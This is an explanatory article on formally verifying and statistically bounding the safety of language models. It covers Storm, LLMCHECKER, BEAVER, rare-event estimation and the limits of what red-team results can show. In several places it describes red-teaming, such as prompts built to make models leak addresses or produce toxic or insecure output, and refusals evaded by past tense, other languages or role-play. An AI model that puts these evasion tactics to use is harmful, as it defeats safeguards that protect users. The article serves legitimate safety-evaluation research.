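When a system involves chance, a bad state is often reachable but unlikely, so knowing only that it can be reached is of little use. A *probabilistic model checker* computes the probability of reaching it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Storm, which has been in development for about ten years.

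Storm often works on a *Markov decision process*, which lists the available actions in each state and, for each action, the probability of every possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines the next state, and the system becomes a Markov chain.

Suppose four squares of ice lie in a row: a hole, square A, square B and a goal. The policy is always to head for the goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slides back one square. Let a and b be the probabilities of eventually falling into the hole from A and from B. Then

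a = 0.2 + 0.8b and b = 0.2a,

so a = 0.2 + 0.16a, which gives a ≈ 0.24. Storm solves systems of equations like this one, up to a small numerical error. Running the agent many times would only give an estimate.

### A language model on a frozen lake

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use a language model as the policy. Their tool begins with the starting state and repeats three steps:

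1. Turn the state into a prompt that explains the task and the current situation.
2. Send the prompt to the model and extract an action from its reply.
3. Look up every state that this action can lead to, and put the new ones in the queue.

When the queue is empty, the tool passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. Unlike in a conversation, the visited set has duplicates to merge here, because the prompt describes only the current state and two routes to the same square produce the same prompt.

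One of the test worlds is a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with squares numbered 0 to 15. The agent starts at square 0 in one corner and tries to reach a frisbee at square 15 in the opposite corner. Squares 5, 7, 11 and 12 are holes. The agent has a one-in-three chance of moving in the direction it chose, and otherwise slides to one side or the other. The edges of the grid block any move off it. The model receives all this in its prompt, with an instruction to reply with one word: LEFT, DOWN, RIGHT or UP.

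| Policy | Probability of falling in | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 39 | 4.2 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 38 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 39 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 39 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 s |
| Network trained by trial and error | 0.18 | 14 | 34 | under 1 s |

An agent that chose directions at random would fall in about 98.6% of the time, so the first four models were hardly better than chance. The trained network did about as well as possible for an agent that keeps trying for the frisbee, since even the best policy reaches it only 82.2% of the time.

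Mistral's perfect score is misleading. The only strategy that fits four states and ten transitions without a fall is to answer UP every time. The agent starts in the top row, where the edge blocks upward moves, so it slides back and forth along squares 0 to 3 forever. It never falls in, but it never reaches the frisbee either. Requiring the agent to reach the frisbee without falling in would have exposed this.

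In one of the other two worlds, a taxi had to reach a petrol station before its fuel ran out, and three of the five models ran out with probability 1. In the other, a simplified stock market, Llama went bankrupt with probability 0.15, and DeepSeek was so slow that the check timed out after five hours.

Each figure applies to one combination of model, prompt wording, action parser and world description. Rewording the prompt may change the model's choices, so it requires a new run. The method also requires the model to give the same reply whenever it sees the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues arrange by fixing the random seed. It covers only agents that keep no history. If the prompt included earlier moves, two routes to the same square would give different prompts and would no longer merge into one state.

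### Networks written by a language model

These were small models, and querying a language model at every state is slow. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has a much stronger model read the description of the world and write the weights of a small neural network, which serves as the policy. Storm checks that network, not the language model that wrote it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each wrote three networks for the frozen lake, and all six achieved the best possible result, 82.2%.

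A taxi world in the same study shows why the share of states where a network chooses a best action is a poor measure of safety. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose a best action in only 37.9% of states, yet it met the requirement with certainty because its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. After the language model edited the network using a list of those mistakes, the network chose a best action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. A single bad decision can cause this failure if the taxi always passes through that state. Given Storm's result, the language model repaired the network in one more round.

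### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

A second tool from the same group, LLMCHECKER, enumerates text instead of actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, fix a prompt and a response length. For each prefix, the tool takes tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has taken k of them. Each of these tokens leads to a new state. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, where the search stops. (Unlike truncated sampling, LLMCHECKER doesn't scale up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps.)

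A scoring function then gives each text a number, for example positive if the text leans towards male words and negative if towards female ones. Storm computes the probability that the score ever crosses a chosen limit.

In one experiment, the prompt was "The player won because", the response was five tokens long, α was 0.8 and k was 15. For Mistral-7B, Storm checked a model with 255,085 states. Generating the description took 6.4 hours, and building and checking the model took another 7 hours. The probability that the text leaned male at some point was 3.65%.

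That figure leaves out whatever went to the terminal states. If each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, then five steps keep

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

and the other 67% is unexamined. The true probability of male-leaning text could then be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. The share kept may be somewhat higher, because the last token added usually takes the total past 80%. It may also be lower, because the limit of 15 tokens can stop the tool before it reaches 80%. Storm could compute the probability of ending in a terminal state, which would turn each result into a proper range.

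For the same reason, a result of zero doesn't prove that a model can't produce a given kind of text. With the same settings, LLMCHECKER built 189,482 states for Llama-2-7b and gave female-leaning text a probability of 0.0000. Such text was almost absent from the outputs it kept, but might be common among those it discarded. A readability experiment used ten tokens and α = 0.6, which could keep as little as 0.6% of the probability.

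Widening the search can change the result. For Gemma-2B with two-token responses and α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the probability of male-leaning text from 0.4% to 0.5% and the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

### Accounting for the unexplored probability

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also explore the responses to a fixed prompt, but their tool tracks the total probability of the responses it hasn't examined. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response satisfies a property, such as containing no toxic language.

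BEAVER stores the prefixes in a *token trie*, a tree in which each branch adds one token and carries that token's probability. The ends of the branches form the *frontier*. Each one is a response that the oracle has found safe, a response that the oracle has found in violation, or something still unresolved. The bounds are

lower bound = total probability of the safe responses,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the violating responses.

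The difference between them is the *unresolved mass*, the total probability of everything the tool hasn't yet classified.

At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved item. If it is a complete response, the oracle checks it. If it is an unfinished prefix, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token and adds the longer prefixes to the frontier. These runs, called *forward passes*, are the method's main use of computation.

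Suppose a model has three tokens: "stop", "go" and an end marker. A driver asks what to do at a red light, and a response violates the property if it contains "go". The first token is "stop" with probability 0.8, "go" with 0.1 and the end marker with 0.1. After any "stop", the next token is the end marker with probability 0.5, "stop" with 0.25 and "go" with 0.25. A response that contains "go" violates the property whatever follows, so the oracle can reject a prefix as soon as "go" appears.

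| Step | Most probable unresolved item | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty prefix (1.00) | Expand; "go" (0.10) violates | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | "stop" (0.80) | Expand; "stop go" (0.20) violates | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | "stop", ended (0.40) | Judge: safe | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | "stop stop" (0.20) | Expand; "stop stop go" (0.05) violates | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | "stop stop", ended (0.10) | Judge: safe | 0.50 | 0.65 |
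| 6 | Empty response (0.10) | Judge: safe | 0.60 | 0.65 |

After three forward passes, only the prefix "stop stop stop" is unresolved, with probability 0.05. This example is simple enough to solve exactly. If q is the probability of a safe ending after a "stop", then q = 0.5 + 0.25q, so q = 2/3. The probability of a safe response is 0.1 + 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.633, which lies between the bounds.

The bounds are valid at every step because every possible response is either already classified or continues exactly one unresolved prefix. Expanding a prefix divides all its probability among its continuations. Judging a response removes its probability from the unresolved mass and either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. The interval therefore never widens, and a tester can stop at any time with valid bounds. This assumes that every response eventually ends, which a length limit guarantees.

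With a realistic vocabulary, BEAVER stores only some continuations. In the experiments, it kept at most 500 tokens at each expansion, chosen from those that make up the top 99% of the probability. It discards the rest, as LLMCHECKER does, but counts their probability as possibly safe when it computes the upper bound. The bounds remain valid and are only slightly wider.

The tester also sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved prefix has a probability above ε. Any tool that expands one prefix per forward pass must expand every prefix more likely than ε to meet this condition. BEAVER expands only those prefixes, so no such tool can meet the condition in fewer passes.

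### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model must not reveal an address from a set of leaked Enron emails. Responses had at most 16 tokens.
- **Secure code.** The model must not continue a program with code that a rule-based detector flags as insecure. Responses had at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity.** No part of the response, read from the beginning, may score 0.5 or more on a classifier called Detoxify. Responses again had at most 32 tokens.

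Each task had 300 prompts, which paired a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. BEAVER certified a prompt as *risky* if its upper bound fell below 90%, meaning the model violates the property more than 10% of the time. It certified a prompt as *safe* if the lower bound reached 90%, so a "safe" prompt may still produce violations up to 10% of the time. All other prompts remained *open*.

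| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 46% of the secure-code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts remained open.

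For comparison, a sampling verifier drew complete responses at random and added up the exact probability of each distinct one. With the same maximum budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on secure code, and it used fewer forward passes. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but the sampler needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

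The gap on toxicity is probably large because a toxic answer can take many forms, each with a tiny probability. The sampler has to collect these forms one by one, while BEAVER can reject a prefix at the first toxic word and count all its continuations at once.

Ordinary sampling would typically have revealed the danger too. The experiment set a stricter standard by requiring the sampler to prove its verdict with certainty. The sampler's budget of 2,500 forward passes allowed about 78 full-length responses per prompt, and Gemma-3-12B violated the toxicity property at least 68% of the time on average. Those 78 responses would typically have included dozens of violations, which is overwhelming statistical evidence of a rate above 10%. BEAVER's advantage on these prompts is that its verdict has no statistical error.

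### The limits of BEAVER's bounds

Tighter bounds take more computation. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to 6,100. Longer responses also take more computation because there are more prefixes to expand. With a limit of 32 tokens, a response that turns toxic at token 33 counts as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer text as the next problem to solve.

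Good behaviour can be particularly hard to certify, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways and each wording may be too improbable for BEAVER to examine. A test of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, showed this difficulty. On toxic prompts, 301 of the 500 chains of reasoning sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reached a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 9 of these and as safe after only one.

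The results also depend on the sampling settings. The main results are for temperature 1 without truncation. When the researchers instead had Qwen3-4B always choose the most likely token, every prompt had a single response and no prompt remained open. On secure code, 215 of the 300 prompts were then safe, up from 53 in the matching run at temperature 1.

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders generally can't use it on a model they can only reach through a company's interface. It also treats those probabilities as exact, but the server's probabilities varied slightly between runs, and repeating the experiment changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. As with any oracle, Detoxify's mistakes carry over into the result.

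### Looking for rare harm

BEAVER examines the most likely text first, so it leaves rare violations until last. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million and the tolerance is 0.001, BEAVER may never reach it, unless the oracle can reject an early, more likely prefix of that response.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search directly for harmful outputs. They compute a harmful direction from the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, as for a steering vector. The search then favours prefixes whose activations point in that direction, as long as they aren't too improbable. Whenever the oracle rejects a prefix, the search adds its probability to a running total.

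The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm even if the activations are a poor guide, because they affect only where the tool searches. A lower bound can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

In a test on Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, with top-k set to 10, the search generated about 1,000 tokens and found a lower bound of 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, so it could only place the probability between 0 and 5.2%, at 95% confidence. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on another prompt, the lower bound was 2 in 100 trillion, which still shows that the harmful response is reachable under top-k sampling, though nobody is likely to see it by repeating the prompt. The oracle in both tests was a short list of forbidden terms, so it couldn't distinguish usable instructions from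 a passing mention.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, their version certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. But the comparison counts only prompts for which the model's output goes wrong more than 10% of the time, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events.

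### One prompt, one world

BEAVER and LLMCHECKER both examine one prompt per run, and a small change to the prompt can change the result. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words and found that male-leaning text was much more probable with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

Checking every prompt is practical only when there are few of them. Working on 32 prompts at a time, BEAVER finished one about every four or five seconds on a single GPU for most models. At that rate, it could check all 1,024 prompts from the benefits form with five multiple-choice questions in under an hour and a half, if the answers were short. The 10 billion possible two-token prompts in a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 1,400 years. Wadhwa and colleagues estimate the share of risky prompts in a larger collection by sampling prompts, which brings back statistical uncertainty.

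The tool that checks policies has a different restriction, because it can visit every reachable state only in the world that someone described. Gross's taxi networks show that even a small change to that world can matter. All six networks written for the ordinary two-job task completed both jobs with certainty. When Gross added a third job without changing the networks, four completed it with certainty and two never did. The proof for two jobs was correct, but it couldn't have revealed this failure, because the two-job world ends before the failure happens.

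### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from small grids to powerful AI in the real world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework that needs a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable behaviour, and a *verifier*, which establishes that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In the frozen lake example, the world model is the description of the grid, the safety specification is the requirement not to fall in, and the verifier is Storm.

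Agustin Martinez Suñe, defending the framework in an online discussion, points out that the specification can include probabilities and doesn't have to require a failure rate of zero. The world model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where the details are uncertain, it can allow outcomes that couldn't really happen. Like any sound abstraction, such a model can therefore raise false alarms.

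In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what the network had learned into Python code, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition has an exact specification and needs no model of the outside world, but Tegmark goes on to conclude that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

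Critics doubt that anyone can supply these for the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, he writes, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

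We can answer part of Dickson's objection by allowing for more than can really happen. For example, file permissions limit what an agent can do, and we can prove this without a theory of physics. The approach works best where engineers have built a barrier like this and can describe it exactly.

Over-approximation is much harder to apply to what an AI might persuade people to do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents Guaranteed Safe AI as suited to systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every way a person might react. The obvious candidate is to assume that any text could make a reader do anything. That is sound, but no AI that writes to people could pass a safety check based on it.

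AI could help write the models, as coding agents did for software in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Those agents could catch mistakes in their models by checking each violation against the real code, but nobody can test a model of an epidemic or a financial crash that way.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn its own world model to predict its surroundings and, at the same time, build a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites early work in which researchers could measure how much error the simplification introduced. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

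*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, found no study within its scope that applied Storm's kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents. It suggests learning a Markov chain from records of what agents have done, then checking the chain. Such a chain can be small enough to check completely, but if it contains only recorded steps, any action missing from the records has a probability of zero. ProbGuard, the one tool in the survey that deals with probabilistic safety, therefore attaches statistical error bounds to the chains it uses.

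## What a clean sample says about failures it did not see

A random sample with no violations still puts an upper limit on how often they happen, like the 5.2% that Nazeri and colleagues got from ordinary sampling. The limit applies to the *harm rate*, the probability that one trial drawn in a stated way and judged by a stated oracle yields a violation.

### The rule of three

Suppose the harm rate is p and a red team runs n independent trials. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sheet would have only a 5% chance:

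(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harm on any of them, the exact formula puts its harm rate below 0.57%, or one in 174, and the rule of three gives 0.58%.

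The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular accident can rule out only a risk above 3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan trials. To show with 90% confidence that a treatment causes hearing loss in fewer than 31% of patients, a trial must treat seven patients without any of them losing their hearing.

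When a sample contains violations, the general method for bounding the violation rate is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. For k violations in n trials, its upper end is the violation rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations is 5%. One violation in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.91%.

BEAVER's bounds are certain, but a statistical bound can be wrong. Testers who always calculate it this way will get a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of evaluations. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.57% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect a rate of 1 in 522 after 520 clean trials.

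An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that 95% bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a developer tests ten kinds of harm with 520 prompts each and all ten tests are clean. Adding the ten 95% bounds gives a bound of 5.7% on the total harm rate. But if the total were that high and spread evenly over the ten kinds, the chance of ten clean tests would be about one in 10 trillion. A single 95% bound calculated from all ten tests together limits the total to about 0.58%.

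### A billion queries a day

At a billion queries a day, a harm rate of only one in a million means about 1,000 violations a day. A clean run on 520 prompts is compatible with as many as 5.7 million violations a day at that volume, even if the queries are just like the test prompts. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

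By the rule of three, bounding the rate below one in a million takes three million clean trials. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the figure at roughly three billion. With fewer trials, the result is nearly always zero violations whatever the true rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that finding zero violations doesn't show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

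The number of expected violations also depends on how the oracle defines failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplied measured failure rates by query volume under several definitions of failure. The broader definitions counted gibberish or any reply that wasn't a refusal, and changing the definition changed how the models compared.

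### How much a clean sheet should change your mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test with no violations. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
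| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of finding no harmful responses below 5% if the harm rate is 1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts. The largest has 2,100, which is too few even for a rate of 0.1%.

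Kaur then asks how far a result should shift someone's opinion between two possibilities. Either the model is risky, with harm rate p, or it is safer, with half that rate. (Kaur chose half because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.) A clean sheet is more likely from the safer model, and it multiplies the odds in that model's favour by

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))ⁿ.

If there is exactly one violation, the exponent becomes n − 1 and the result halves, because the safer model is half as likely to produce a violation on any prompt. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into odds and adds a row for 0.2%, using the same formulas.

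| Risky model's harm rate | No violations | One violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for safer | 6.8 to 1 for safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for safer | 1.8 to 1 for safer |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for safer | 1.2 to 1 for risky |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for safer | 1.5 to 1 for risky |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for safer | 1.95 to 1 for risky |

Kaur correctly concludes that a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single violation when the harm rate is above about 0.13%, but this is easy to misread because both results can favour the safer model. At 1%, a risky model would produce about five violations in 520 prompts and a safer one two or three, so a single violation is closer to what the safer model would produce. A clean sheet outweighs a violation that favours the risky model only when the harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

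As harms get rarer, a violation becomes stronger evidence, and a clean sample quickly becomes almost no evidence. Kaur also notes that testers who can reproduce a violation have answered a separate question, whether the model can produce the output at all, and no number of clean trials can change that answer.

### Campaigns and families of prompts

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but a skilled red-teamer reads each reply and adjusts the next prompt. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. For n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, whereas counting the hundred prompts as separate trials would give 3%. The 95% bound is on the probability that such a campaign succeeds, rather than the probability that a single prompt does.

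One red-teaming campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would break a risky model 90% of the time and a safer one 10% of the time. If it fails to break the model under test, the odds shift by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1 in favour of the safer model. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much if the risky model's harm rate were 0.1%. But if the campaign would break the safer model 85% of the time, its failure would shift the odds by only 1.5 to 1. Even five such failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

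These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the first one, a lab has to run its campaign on a model it knows has the fault. Kaur writes that labs often build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them.

Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of the problem, because many of their prompts are variations on the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds little. The usual correction divides n by the *design effect*,

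1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The *effective sample size* is then about 274, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. In families of 25, the same 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the bound is about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

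Responses to the same prompt are also related. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the harm rate per response. That rate matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

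### Test prompts and real queries

The most important assumption is that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. Call the test distribution Q and the deployment distribution P. Kaur argues that a clean sample from Q sets no limit on the harm rate under P. Suppose the model misbehaves on every prompt in some set A and on no others. If Q almost never produces a prompt from A, the test will almost certainly be clean. But the deployed model would fail nearly all the time if P produced prompts from A nearly all the time.

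For example, A might be all prompts in Welsh, while the test uses only English prompts. A million more English prompts would lower the bound for English but provide no information about Welsh.

To conclude anything about deployment, the tester needs an assumption that links the distribution of prompts there to the distribution in the test. For example, the tester could assume that no prompt is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the test. The harm rate in deployment is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 clean prompts give a bound of 5.7%. This assumption fails for an open text box, because users can send prompts that the test could never have drawn.

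If the test prompts are more dangerous than ordinary ones, the real failure rate for ordinary users is plausibly lower than the test suggests. This is less likely to hold for attackers, who can get round a refusal by putting the same request in the past tense, in another language or in a role-play.

Kaur also measured how much test prompts differ from real ones by comparing AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries when measured by shared words, and 0.19 and 0.055 when a neural network compared their meanings. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them doesn't represent ordinary use.

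Part of this gap is deliberate, since benchmark designers want to imitate attackers and few ordinary users ask how to build a bomb. The benchmarks could differ greatly from everyday traffic and still resemble real attacks. Kaur couldn't check whether they do, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test that records only "clean" or "harmful" can't distinguish between some very different models. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of producing harm on every prompt, while another always produces harm on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With one response per prompt, both have a harm rate of 1%. If an attacker picks a random prompt and tries it 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63% for the first model and 1% for the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with a fixed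 number of responses per prompt can generally give only a range for this chance over any larger number of attempts, however many prompts it includes.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the differences between prompts to predict failures that a test hasn't seen. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to it shows the harmful behaviour. This takes either many sampled responses or, for one specific harmful sentence, a direct calculation from the token probabilities.
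2. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the plot nearly straight.

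Suppose the top one in ten prompts reach an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the top one in 100 reach 10⁻⁴ and the top one in 1,000 reach 10⁻². The exponent halves at each step. If the pattern continues, the top one in 10,000 will reach 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the top one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32%. If the worst of 1,000 test prompts succeeded about once in 100 attempts, we would then expect a deployment of 100,000 prompts to include one that succeeds about a third of the time.

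Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

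The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence. A smaller one counted any response with a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

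*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries is a factor of a million. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so their results don't cover a change from Q to P.

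Even with a shared distribution, a dangerous kind of prompt may be too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

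They argue that a better forecaster can't fix this if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They propose training the model itself so that its most dangerous prompts follow the line. For a small Qwen model, this typically cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts to about a third.

### Steering the sampler towards rare text

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare response to a single prompt. *Importance sampling* draws responses from a distorted version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the distortion. If the distortion makes each violation 100,000 times as likely, each one counts as only 1/100,000 of a violation. So if 10% of the distorted samples are violations, the estimated harm rate is one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues,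 2026) uses activation steering to create the distorted model.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and bias the choice of which texts to keep. They studied TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. A standard formula based on the length of words and sentences gives each text x a difficulty score φ(x). The aim is to sample each text with probability

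p(x) × e^(−λφ(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the model's own probability, λ sets the strength of the bias, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Negative values of λ favour difficult text. The procedure is:

1. Take a 100-token continuation of the prompt, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
2. Keep or reject the new version by a rule that makes the texts follow the biased distribution in the long run.
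3. Repeat this many times, increasing the bias in ten stages.
4. Weight the texts to cancel the bias and combine all the stages, along with some ordinary samples, into one estimate. Z is unknown for each stage, so the calculation estimates it at the same time.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a method that, according to the conference's summary, used 8 million generations to reach texts with properties that should occur only once in a hundred trillion samples. Eight million ordinary samples containing no such texts could only have put an upper bound of about 4 in 10 million on their rate. Some of the hardest texts repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times in a character's name. No human would write this, but the model gave it a fairly high probability.

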